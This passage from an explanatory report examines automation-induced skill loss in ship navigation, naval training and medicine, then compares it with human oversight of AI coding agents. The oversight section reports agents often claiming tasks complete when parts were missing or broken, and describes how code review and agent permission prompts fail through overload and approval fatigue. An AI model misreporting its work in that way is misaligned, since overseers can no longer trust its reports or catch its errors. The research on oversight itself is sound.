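The same standards, revised in 2016, also require crews to verify the position at every fix by all available means, such as soundings and visual observations. These checks may keep the skill alive better than a separate practice rule, because the officer practises while doing something useful. The international requirement for independent position checks could serve the same purpose on merchant ships. DMAIB wants inspectors to accept radar overlay as a way of meeting it. That would probably lead to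 more checks, but it would also remove one of the last routine reasons to plot a fix.

Counting how often people practice does not establish how much practice is enough. Gan and Gan point out that none of the evidence they reviewed, including these recency rules, isolates how a change in practice affects people's later ability to detect errors unaided. The *Korsvika*'s two crossings a shift and the pilots' three landings in 90 days are both reasonable guesses.

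### What practice costs

Gan and Gan note that manual work gives up the immediate speed, volume and cost advantages of automation. On a ferry, the obvious cost is fuel. Suppose that a hand-steered crossing uses 5% more than an automatic one, and that the crew steers two crossings in every ten. The total then rises by

0.05 × 0.2 = 1%

The 5% figure is invented, and a good navigator might do better. But even a small cost recurs every day, and the benefit may not appear for years. A manager who compares this month's fuel bills will see only the cost, which may be why the *Korsvika*'s crew needed a written procedure to protect their practice.

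Practice also adds some risk. An officer who steers by hand has to switch the automation off and later back on, and can lose track of the mode at each change, as the officers of HMNZS *Manawanui* did. Two of the navigators on the *Korsvika*, who had nicknamed the automation Betty after its female voice, guarded against this by announcing that "Betty's taking care of it" so that the colleague beside them knew which mode was on.

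A harder problem is that routine practice can differ from the emergency it is meant to prepare people for. A navigator who chooses to steer by hand knows that the automation is off and that the instruments work. When the satellite position is false, the navigator doesn't know that something is wrong or which instrument to believe. Hundreds of manual crossings in good visibility might not help much with that. The *Korsvika*'s crew had somewhat better practice than most because they also took over for small boats and rough seas, but they could see those hazards through the window.

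The reactor rules deal with this by specifying which failures operators must practise handling. Every two years, for example, operators have to practise for a broken nuclear instrument and a malfunction in an automatic control system. A comparable rule for ships could require every officer to practise dealing with a frozen chart, a lost satellite signal and a displayed position that is wrong by a mile. Few masters would allow a false position on a real voyage, so officers would have to practise that in a simulator.

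## Do courses, simulators and competence tests work?

A company that sends its officers on a simulator course can easily prove that they attended. It is much harder to prove that, a year later and alone on the bridge at night, they would notice a false position. Studies of training measure many things between these two extremes. From the weakest evidence to the strongest, the outcomes are:

1. Attendance: the officer completed the course.
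2. Satisfaction: the officer liked it or felt more confident afterwards.
3. Knowledge: the officer answers questions correctly.
4. Simulator performance: the officer handles a simulated situation well.
5. Conduct at sea: the officer does the same on ordinary watches.
6. Accidents: fewer ships run aground or collide.

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (Dutta and Louis, 2026) describes an earlier comparison of two training programs for keyhole surgery. Participants strongly preferred one program, but it was no more effective than the other. People also don't always apply what they know. The second officer of the *Muros* knew how to check a single leg of a route but rarely did so.

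### Forty hours of ECDIS

The standard 40-hour ECDIS course may not use the same model officers will use at sea. Voyage planners in the joint British and Danish study worried that the course was too short. Some users said it dealt mostly with operating the simulator and too little with the system's limits and errors.

DMAIB reviewed the official syllabus and interviewed course providers, and found a different gap. The courses did cover functions and limitations, but spent less time on when to use the functions. For example, an officer has to decide how far ahead the look-ahead zone should extend, and how to divide attention between the ECDIS, the radar and the window. Both complaints may be fair, since course quality varied and some instructors had no practical experience with ECDIS.

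After the general ECDIS course, officers have to learn the model on their own ship. Some just signed a checklist after barely touching the equipment, while others did exercises tailored to their system in a bridge simulator. Officers generally preferred an instructor and real equipment to computer-based self-study, which suffered from slow connections and had to be done on leave. One second officer said too much time had passed between the course and first using ECDIS on board.

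Large shipping companies could train officers in their own simulators, but others relied entirely on self-study and use of the equipment on board. Most knew their officers needed more or better training but were unsure what form it should take. One company's safety manager described being stuck "between the money men and the need to train".

Organised learning tended to stop once officers could manage their daily tasks. The experts mostly worked for cruise lines and tanker operators that trained their officers thoroughly. A few companies, mainly cruise lines, had also given voyage planning to higher-ranking officers and developed new procedures for electronic navigation. Because these changes accompanied the training, it isn't clear from the study how much of the expertise came from the training itself.

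A certificate from a course on the right equipment doesn't guarantee competence. The officers of the *Ovit* had trained ashore on the ship's own system, but Offshore Energy's *MAIB* quotes the chief inspector as calling their knowledge of it "wholly inadequate". One accident can't show that such courses generally fail.

DMAIB called the five-day course and learning on the job "far from sufficient" for critical safety equipment. That conclusion is reasonable given what officers could and couldn't explain, but the study did not compare officers with different amounts of training, so it gives little idea of what would be sufficient.

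The US Navy once tried self-study on a much larger scale. According to *Navy Readiness* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, the Navy abolished its six-month course for new ship's officers in 2003. Officers instead learnt from software aboard their first ship, which saved about $50 million a year. In 2010 GAO found that the Navy had no measure of the effect on officers' performance and recommended that it develop one. The Navy agreed but never did so, and it returned to classrooms and simulators late that year. It therefore doesn't know how much skill was lost, although this could have been one of the best tests of self-study in seafaring.

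### Two collisions in one summer

At about 01:30 on 17 June 2017, the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with the container ship *ACX Crystal* off Japan, killing seven of the destroyer's crew. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* describes two ships on crossing courses, the destroyer heading south at 22 knots and the container ship east-northeast at 18.5. The collision rules required the *Fitzgerald* to keep clear. Neither crew radioed the other, and the watch officers tried to avoid the collision only in the last seconds.

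If both ships held steady courses, they were closing at about 34 knots and were more than five miles apart ten minutes before the collision. The NTSB blamed the *Fitzgerald*'s bridge team for not acting early, and cited poor communication with the combat information center, where other sailors were tracking nearby vessels. It also criticised the Navy for its oversight of schedules, training and fatigue, and the container ship's watch officer for reacting late. The summary mentions no automation failure.

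The controls played a much larger part two months later, on 21 August, when the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait. According to the NTSB's findings, reprinted in PassageMaker, the crew wanted to move control of the engines from the helmsman to a second sailor at a station called the lee helm. In the process, someone accidentally moved control of the steering there too. The helmsman could no longer steer and thought the equipment had failed.

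The lee helmsman was then ordered to slow down. The throttles for the two propellers were not linked on the touch screen, and he reduced power only on the port side. With more thrust on the starboard side, the ship turned faster to port, into the tanker's path. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

The steering machinery had been working the whole time. According to the findings, the crew could have regained control by pressing an emergency button and would probably have avoided the collision. The officers of HMNZS *Manawanui* made a similar mistake seven years later, when they thought their ship's thrusters had failed but it was in autopilot.

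The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's ineffective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The bridge's written instructions did not explain how to transfer control between stations, and training had not ensured that the crew could do it. The NTSB also found that the touch screen's design made the crew's errors more likely and that the lee helmsman was acutely fatigued. A longer course could have taught the crew how to transfer control, but it would have done little about the touch screen's design or the lee helmsman's fatigue.

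### What 164 officers could do

The collisions prompted the Navy to test ship handling directly. Between January and March 2018, it put 164 randomly chosen junior officers through an exercise in bridge simulators, according to Navy Times' *Troubling US Navy review finds widespread shortfalls in basic seamanship* (2018). All were on their first tour at sea and had qualified as officer of the deck, the Navy's equivalent of officer of the watch. Three inspectors from outside each officer's chain of command graded the exercise.

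| Inspectors' grade | Officers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No concerns | 27 | 16% |
| Some concerns | 108 | 66% |
| Significant concerns | 29 | 18% |

Either 27 or 135 of them passed, depending on what counts as a pass. Officials at the Surface Warfare Officers School, which ran the test, told GAO that the 29 in the lowest group probably should not have held the qualification, because they had broken fundamental rules of ship handling, among other problems.

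A written exam on the collision rules would have missed the officers' weaknesses. They knew the rules well but had trouble applying them, especially in poor visibility, and they also struggled with radar. Most kept clear of close encounters, but those who got into immediate danger of a collision often could not act decisively to escape.

Vice Admiral Richard Brown, who commanded the Navy's surface ships in the Pacific, called the results "sobering". He later told critics that the review had deliberately tested the most inexperienced officers and did not determine who was "safe or unsafe" (Washington Times, 2018). The point about inexperience is fair. Some of the officers had qualified only weeks earlier, so the results do not describe the Navy's officers in general. Nor does any simulator test determine who is safe on a real ship, where an officer has a team and can call the captain. But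 these officers were already qualified to take charge of a warship's bridge.

The test is more useful for studying skills that officers never learnt than skills they have lost. In one discussion with GAO, officers said they had qualified without standing a watch at sea. *Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency* (Cunha and Salazar, 2020) analysed a second round of tests, on 66 officers in 2019. The median officer had 200 hours of experience near the end of a first tour, and the least experienced 5% had 18 hours or less. A merchant officer who stands two four-hour watches a day reaches 200 hours in 25 days.

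### Three times the training

The Navy responded mainly by lengthening the training. The table gives GAO's figures for the hours of ship-handling instruction required for new officers. These hours include classroom and simulator time but not practice at sea.

| Course | Before the collisions | From June 2019 | Planned for 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic course | 113 | 126 | 126 |
| New course before the first tour | none | 158 | 241 |
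| New course after the first tour | none | none | 102 |
| Advanced course | 61 | 77 | 66 |
| Total | 174 | 361 | 535 |

Radar training in the basic course rose from 2 hours to 11. The Navy also planned two new simulator centres, in San Diego and Norfolk, as part of a programme costing about $467 million up to 2025. It introduced ten checks of officers' skills at set points in their careers and made existing ones stricter. Candidates for command could previously retake the ship-handling test until they passed. In 2018 the school limited them to three attempts, and 5 of the 256 officers tested that year lost their chance of promotion beyond department head.

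Hours of training measure only attendance, so a trial version of the new course given before the first tour provides better evidence. The school tested 18 of its students with no experience at sea by the same standards it had used for the 164 qualified officers. In some cases, the students did better than officers with more than a year at sea.

This is encouraging, but "in some cases" doesn't show how the average student did. The students had also just finished a simulator-based course, while many of the qualified officers had not practised recently. Testing the same students again after a year on a ship would show how much of their advantage lasted.

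The Navy modelled its new programme on training for the littoral combat ship, a small warship whose officers already learnt mainly in simulators. It told GAO that ten years of experience had validated this approach, because these officers often handled ships better than other officers did, both at sea and in assessments. If so, that would be evidence of better conduct at sea, but GAO's report gives no figures to support the claim. In June 2019 one of these ships, USS *Billings*, struck a merchant ship while leaving a pier in Montreal. Neither a single accident nor a few impressive officers can settle whether the Navy is right.

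### Did the officers get better?

The 2019 scores were almost identical to those of 2018. GAO separately reported that 38 officers tested by July 2019, who may be among the 66, had not improved either. These results do not show whether the new courses work, because GAO's 38 officers had taken the basic course in 2017, before the changes. Navy officials said the only change those officers had experienced was greater awareness of the importance of safe ship handling. If so, that awareness did not noticeably raise their scores.

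A small improvement could have escaped notice, however. If 16.5% of officers in each year would earn the top grade, the standard error of the difference between samples of 164 and 66 is

√(0.165 × 0.835 × (1/164 + 1/66)) ≈ 0.054

The share of officers without concerns would have had to rise by about 11 percentage points, from 16% to 27%, for the increase to be twice its standard error.

The small second sample may also explain why the two rounds gave different results on experience. *Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency* (Cunha and Dearth, 2019) found that officers with more experience on the bridge did better in the 2018 exercise, even after allowing for other differences. The 2019 analysis found no such correlation. The standard error of a weak correlation is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of officers, which gives 0.08 for the first round and 0.12 for the second.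 A true correlation of 0.2 would therefore probably show up in 2018 but could easily be missed in 2019. Written knowledge was correlated with performance in both rounds.

The analysts could not establish how quickly the skills fade. In 2019 most officers had not stood a watch in the previous 90 days, which left few recently practised officers to compare them with. An American airline pilot who had not landed an aircraft in 90 days would have to requalify.

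GAO criticised the Navy in 2019 for preparing to give officers hundreds of hours of training without a proper plan to measure its effect. The Navy did not intend to continue the independent tests beyond 2021, although the first officers to complete the full new course would not finish their first tour until 2024. It had no regular way to ask officers across the fleet how well the courses had prepared them. It also had no plan to analyse the logbooks officers now used to record their experience, and some officers were not filling them in.

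The Navy has since dealt with all four of GAO's recommendations. GAO reported in its follow-up that the ten skill checks were in place by March 2022 and that more than 1,500 officers a year now take tests of their ability as officer of the deck. The Navy gives these tests before new training begins, so the scores reflect what officers have retained from earlier courses and time at sea. It has also compared the logbooks of more than 1,400 officers with their test scores and used the results to help decide how many hours of watchkeeping an officer needs to qualify.

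These data are excellent for measuring whether the reforms worked. But GAO's follow-up describes what the Navy measures without giving any scores, so it doesn't show whether ship handling has improved. Closing a recommendation means the Navy did what GAO asked, which was to set up the measurements.

Accident figures will take much longer to provide an answer. Navy officials told GAO it could take 16 years or more to know whether the training produces better captains, because new officers take that long to reach command. Serious collisions are also rare. Suppose that a fleet has one fatal collision every five years on average and that its new training has no effect. The chance of going five years without one is still

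e^(−5/5) ≈ 37%

and the chance of going 15 years without one is about 5%. A navy that waited for accidents to prove its training worked would have to wait most of an officer's career.

### Throttles that sailors can feel

The Navy also decided to change the equipment. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that surveys after the collisions showed an overwhelming preference for mechanical controls. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw shipbuilding, said that the Navy had made the destroyers' controls "overly complex". The Navy had no specification for the bridge's design, so the shipbuilders had a large say in it. The Navy planned to install the first physical throttles in the summer of 2020 and eventually to fit them on every destroyer with touch-screen ones.

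A survey of preferences is only evidence of satisfaction, and as the comparison of surgery trainers showed, people can prefer something that does not improve their performance. A better argument for physical throttles is that they make it easier to tell whether both propellers are turning at the same speed, according to a report quoted by Task & Purpose. A sailor with a hand on two levers can feel that one is further forward, which is what the *McCain*'s lee helmsman needed to notice. Physical throttles would help less with the earlier mistake, the accidental transfer of steering.

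A simulator could test the change quickly. Crews could slow the ship and transfer control with each kind of throttle, in random order, while researchers counted mismatched throttles and measured how long crews took to correct them. A new control also helps every sailor who uses it, including tired ones, whereas each new crew needs training.

Galinis's colleague Rear Admiral Lorin Selby wanted information such as the ship's heading to appear in the same place on every screen. Sailors would then have less to relearn when they change ships. New Zealand's navy also acknowledged this need to relearn as a problem after losing the *Manawanui*.

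### Can a course teach teamwork?

The *Fitzgerald*'s watch officers failed to share information with the sailors tracking nearby ships. Bridge resource management is a course meant to prevent such failures by teaching officers to use all the people and equipment available to them. It developed from airline training and covers communication, leadership, decisions under pressure and awareness of the situation. International rules require officers to show that they know its principles to get or renew a certificate.

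Instructors mostly judge the results of training by watching a simulator exercise from another room. Atik (2019), in *Eye Tracking for Assessment of Situational Awareness in Bridge Resource Management Training*, points out that this can mislead them, because an experienced officer may do well despite a poor grasp of the situation, while a novice who understands it may still fail. Research on anaesthetists also suggests that observation can be unreliable. A study using hidden video found that they spent 5% of their time looking at the patient monitor, while another using eye trackers found 30%. The studies observed different people, which may explain part of the gap.

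Atik had 15 experienced officers and 30 cadets wear eye-tracking glasses during a 13-minute exercise in heavy traffic. Half of the cadets had been to sea. The officers and the novice cadets differed significantly in how long they looked at things. Eye tracking may therefore help instructors see what a trainee has overlooked.

The experiment did not compare people before and after the course, so it does not test whether the course works. It also measured one person's lookout more than a team's cooperation, since each participant acted as the officer of the watch. Cunha and Dearth offer a little indirect evidence from the 2018 tests, in which the time since an officer had last taken the course made no significant difference to the simulator score. But they had limited information on this, and comparing recent students with earlier ones cannot show how officers would have scored without the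 course.

The case for teamwork training therefore rests mainly on accidents in which teamwork failed. Those accidents are a good reason to teach teamwork, but they don't show that a particular course improves it. Researchers could test a course better by randomly assigning bridge teams to take it now or six months later, then giving all of them an exercise in which the captain makes a mistake. They would record whether anyone spoke up, and how soon. Testing the *Royal Majesty*'s officers this way might have revealed more than asking them whether they believed in teamwork.

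### Ninety minutes with an adaptive trainer

Dutta and Louis ran a randomised trial of training in the collision rules. They assigned 30 university students in Nevada to one of two versions of a computer simulator, 15 to each. In both versions, students looked at simulated traffic, identified the ship that posed a risk, filled in a report and recommended a manoeuvre under the rules. The session lasted about 90 minutes, including tests and a survey.

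The adaptive version became harder as the student progressed. It represented difficulty by a number from 0 to 1, starting at 0.2, and updated it after each exercise:

new difficulty = old difficulty + 0.05 × score

The score also ran from 0 to 1. A student who scored 0.8 on the first exercise would move from a difficulty of 0.20 to 0.24. Harder exercises had more ships, less time before the closest approach and a later time of day, with darkness at the hardest levels. This version also showed students their mistakes immediately. The other version stayed at the beginner level and gave feedback only at the end of a quiz.

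| | Adaptive trainer | Fixed trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Score before practice | 57.1% | 62.3% |
| Score after practice | 74.3% | 61.4% |
| Seconds per question before | 91.9 | 90.0 |
| Seconds per question after | 79.5 | 99.4 |

The adaptive group gained 17 points, a large effect for such a short session, while the other group gained nothing. The difference in final scores was statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

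What caused it is less clear, because the second test favoured the adaptive group. It contained six beginner questions and four intermediate ones, and the intermediate questions counted double. They therefore made up

(4 × 2) ÷ (6 + 4 × 2) ≈ 57%

of the score. Every student in the adaptive group had reached the intermediate level during practice, while the other group had practised only at the beginner level. A fixed trainer set to the intermediate level might have done much better.

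Adapting the exercises to each student may also have made little difference. The formula can never make an exercise easier, even after a student fails completely, so the difficulty rose for everyone in the adaptive group. A trainer that gave immediate feedback and made each exercise slightly harder for everybody might have worked just as well. Dutta and Louis plan to test feedback and difficulty separately, and to let the difficulty fall as well as rise.

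Even so, the trial is a good model for maritime training research because it used random assignment and measured performance as well as opinions. But the students were not working officers, and nobody tested them again later or on a ship. The qualified officers in the Navy's tests knew the rules but had trouble applying them, so this kind of practice could help them. Repeating the trial with junior officers and testing them again six months later would show whether it does.

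### Practising with automation that fails

An officer who has trained only with working equipment may know that a satellite position can be wrong without really expecting it. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether experiencing failures changes this. In a laboratory, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. During training, the researchers exposed some participants to wrong diagnoses and only warned the others that the aid could be wrong.

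Those who had experienced failures later checked more of the information behind the aid's recommendations. Checking matters because people who followed a false recommendation tended to have checked little. The experiment was small and did not involve ships, but it measured the kind of checking that was missing on the *Royal Majesty*. It suggests that experiencing a failure works better than a warning. DMAIB similarly found that officers fully understood position checks only after a bad chart or a lost signal.

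The effect may not last at sea, where the equipment nearly always works. Suppose that an officer sees one false position in 20 simulator exercises, then stands 380 watches without another. If the officer gives exercises and watches equal weight, the apparent failure rate falls from

1 ÷ 20 = 5% to 1 ÷ 400 = 0.25%

At two watches a day, this takes a little over six months. People do not tally their experience this exactly, and a memorable failure may influence them more than a quiet watch does. Still, the example suggests that failure training needs repeating, and that researchers should test its effect after months of uneventful work as well as on the day of the course.

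Like the simulator tests described earlier, this training should mix failures with correct readings, so that officers don't learn to distrust everything. It should also vary the failures, because officers who have practised only with a frozen screen may miss a failure like the *Royal Majesty*'s, in which the map kept moving smoothly.

After the 2018 tests, the Navy ordered crews to practise regularly in the simulator how to escape imminent collisions. Brown said that these exercises had shown "significant promise" in reducing junior officers' paralysis. The exercises address the last minutes before an accident, when the officer already knows that something is wrong. Training with false positions or accidental transfers of control would address the earlier problem of noticing that something is wrong.

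### From the simulator to the ship

Measuring conduct at sea may cost shipping companies less than they expect. An ECDIS course should lead officers to choose a suitable safety contour, turn on the look-ahead function and check the route on a detailed chart. A superintendent visiting a ship can inspect the first two in minutes. A company with 40 ships could train the officers on 20 of them, chosen at random, inspect all 40 ships six months later, and then train the remaining officers.

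Suppose that 50% of the untrained ships and 80% of the trained ones have suitable settings. The difference of 30 percentage points has a standard error of about

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.14

so it would be slightly more than twice the standard error. The inspections would have to be unannounced, because an officer who expects one can correct the settings that morning. Officers also change ships, and the company would have to keep trained officers from joining untrained crews during the study. The result still wouldn't prove that the ships were safer, but it would show whether the course had changed anything on board.

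Nobody appears to have reported such a trial, and none of the evidence for the countermeasures below shows a measured improvement in conduct at sea or a measured reduction in accidents. The table includes two countermeasures covered earlier, NorthStandard's online assessments and regular manual practice.

| Countermeasure | Best evidence | Highest outcome shown |
|---|---|---|
| General ECDIS course | Officers in the joint study had taken it, but most struggled to explain settings and sensor errors | Attendance |
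| Thorough training on the ship's own ECDIS | Expert users came from companies that provided it; the *Ovit*'s officers are a counterexample | Knowledge, by association only |
| Computer-based self-study | The Navy used it from 2003 to 2010 without measuring the effect | Attendance |
| NorthStandard's online assessments | People who retook them scored higher, partly perhaps from memory | Knowledge |
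| The Navy's longer courses | Some of 18 new students outperformed qualified officers | Simulator performance, without a controlled comparison |
| Repeated competence tests | More than 1,500 naval officers take them each year; GAO gives no trend in scores | None; the tests measure skill, and their effect on it is unknown |
| Physical throttles | Sailors preferred them; the *McCain* findings show which error they could prevent | Satisfaction |
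| Bridge resource management | Time since the course made no significant difference to naval officers' scores, on limited data | Attendance |
| Adaptive training in the collision rules | Randomised trial with 30 students | Simulator performance on the same day |
| Training with automation failures | Laboratory experiment with 24 people | Simulator performance, outside shipping |
| Regular manual practice | Airline pilots with more recent practice flew more accurately | Simulator performance, by association only |

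## Do people who oversee AI systems face the same loss?

Nobody appears to have measured whether years of electronic navigation make officers worse at finding a ship's position by hand, but researchers have measured something similar in doctors who look for early signs of bowel cancer. In a colonoscopy, the doctor passes a camera through the bowel and searches for polyps, especially adenomas, a kind that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that draws a box on the video around anything that might be a polyp. A doctor who gets used to the boxes might miss more polyps without them.

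### Colonoscopies without the AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) used the records of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

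But the study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI or avoid it, so anything else that changed between the periods could have caused the drop. The review mentions the mix of patients, the season and longer-term trends. Gan and Gan add changes in effort, which a heavier workload might cause. The review found no other study that directly tested doctors' unaided performance after they had worked with AI.

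Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have searched less thoroughly rather than lost their ability to recognise an adenoma. Experts are unlikely to forget so quickly what one looks like, and these doctors still did an average of 34 colonoscopies each without AI in those three months. An earlier eye-tracking study by Troya and others found that people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used the AI, and that habit could persist when the AI is off.

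In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a loose follow-up from Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, which a doctor can judge on the spot, instead of adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm.

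| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after giving up the AI than before using it. The trial can't rule out a modest loss, though. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio (the odds of finding a polyp afterwards divided by the odds before) goes down to 0.76. The odds before were 0.283 ÷ 0.717 ≈ 0.395, so the lower end of the interval gives

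0.395 × 0.76 ≈ 0.30, or a detection rate of about 23%

which would be nearly as large a fall as the Polish one. The AI also made no significant difference to these doctors while it was on, so they may never have come to depend on it.

Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other colonoscopies, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may be real but temporary. That would reassure a hospital that plans to give up AI more than one that needs its doctors to cope when the AI breaks down. Those doctors will have been using AI until it fails, just as a ship's officer uses the satellite signal until it is lost, so the Polish study is closer to their situation.

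### Learning to program with AI

The Polish doctors had learnt their skill before the AI arrived. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what happens when people use AI while learning. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to do two short tasks with it. One randomly assigned group could consult a chatbot that was able to write the complete answers, while the other worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

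The AI group was not significantly faster. It averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without AI, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill an overseer needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the gap arose because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

Some people learnt a good deal while using AI. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using it:

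| How people used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had the AI write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
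| Repeatedly had the AI find or check for errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly better than the group without AI, while the 12 in the last three averaged about 33%. But people chose their own methods, and someone who wants to understand a library will probably learn more with any tool. An experiment that assigned the methods at random could show whether asking for explanations itself helps.

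In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code itself, while the others used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic pieces of code. The students with the agent did better on the game but understood their own code less. When everyone had to add features without an agent, those who had used one did hardly any better than the rest, although most of them had started from a better program. They still preferred the agent.

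Among the students with agents, those who knew more about web programming understood their code better, but their games were no more accurate than the novices'. So nobody could have told from the finished games which students were fit to oversee the agent.

Both experiments concern skills that people never acquired, and both tested them on the same day. The results apply more to a cadet who has only ever used ECDIS than to an officer who has stopped plotting. Working programmers may also still get some practice. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that with AI they read less documentation and stepped through code less often to see what it does, but found and fixed bugs about as much as before.

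### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Programmers normally submit a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the main code. Most human oversight of AI-written code is supposed to happen during this review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output of pull requests with AI. When the company reached that goal ten months later, it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

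| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. If the figures share a starting point, then for every 100 pull requests that the company once handled, 11 had no human reviewer. It later handled 310 in the same time, of which

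310 × 0.32 ≈ 99

had none, nine times as many. Yet the share of changes that the company had to reverse did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that reversals miss many defects, including code that becomes hard to maintain. Nothing in the study suggests that the reviewers had become less skilled. They had twice as much to review.

Public projects give a mixed picture. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of AI-written pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review. This sounds like neglect, but in projects that had both kinds, AI-written pull requests were slightly more likely than human-written ones to get a review (71% against 65%). Counting every review in which a person took part gives almost the same share for both:

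AI-written: (552 + 2,344) ÷ 9,616 ≈ 30%

Human-written: (920 + 798) ÷ 5,574 ≈ 31%

About a quarter of the human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% of those on human-written changes.

Agents also need supervision while they work, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Many therefore ask permission before acting. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look, which was not significantly different from the 67% among the others. Of the developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices involving agents, 70% approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those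 who did not, and a difference remained after allowing for how much they used agents. Knowing about a danger evidently doesn't make people check for it, but these are developers' own accounts, and some quick approvals are sensible because the action is harmless.

People can also check diligently and still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others. They ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. The hourly fixes on the *Royal Majesty* were useless for the same reason. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one company, and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee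 that the code was correct.

A better display may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that spelt out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't meaningfully change their accuracy.

None of these studies tested reviewers before they began using AI and again later, so they can't show skill decay. They are much better evidence of overload and of checks that could not have revealed the error.

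### Where the comparison with ships holds

Navigators and people who oversee AI systems are both formally responsible for catching errors but have little time or reason to look for them. Permission requests from AI agents also resemble bridge alarms, since most need no action and each interrupts other work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call the result "approval fatigue". If real dangers are rare, a developer who approves every request will nearly always be right, as will a navigator who dismisses every depth alarm.

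The comparison is weaker on reliability. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver had worked well for more than three years, whereas 41% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues often had agents report a task as complete when parts were missing or broken. Frequent errors give overseers practice and a reason to stay suspicious. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most of 239 practitioners said they started out trusting AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. As agents improve, their overseers will see fewer errors and be in much the same position as the *Royal Majesty*'s officers.

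### Where the comparison breaks down

A navigator near the coast has independent checks on the satellite position, such as radar and water depth. Some AI work offers a similar check. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents that did the detailed work, often by judging whether the results made physical sense. The agents tended to find problems through code and logs.

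For other work, such as a summary of 500 documents, the only independent check may be to do the job again. Tests help with software, but an agent that misunderstood the task may write tests based on the same misunderstanding. The tests and the program will then agree, just as the *Royal Majesty*'s two dead-reckoning calculations did.

Another difference is that most of today's navigators learnt to plot a position before they came to rely on ECDIS, while some people now use an agent from their first day of programming. This difference is shrinking, though, as cadets who have barely plotted a fix at sea become officers.

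AI systems also change much faster than bridge equipment. Between July 2025 and February 2026, the company that He and colleagues studied adopted a second AI coding tool and dropped its first, and three major new models came out. After an overseer learns a system's typical mistakes, the next version may make different ones. General knowledge, such as how to read code or what healthy tissue looks like, should stay useful longer. The research also becomes outdated. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, and Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1, both now well behind the best systems.

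Finally, the AI may be better at the task than its overseer. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 31.9% before they had it. Even if they kept all of their unaided skill, their rate would fall back to 31.9% if the AI failed.

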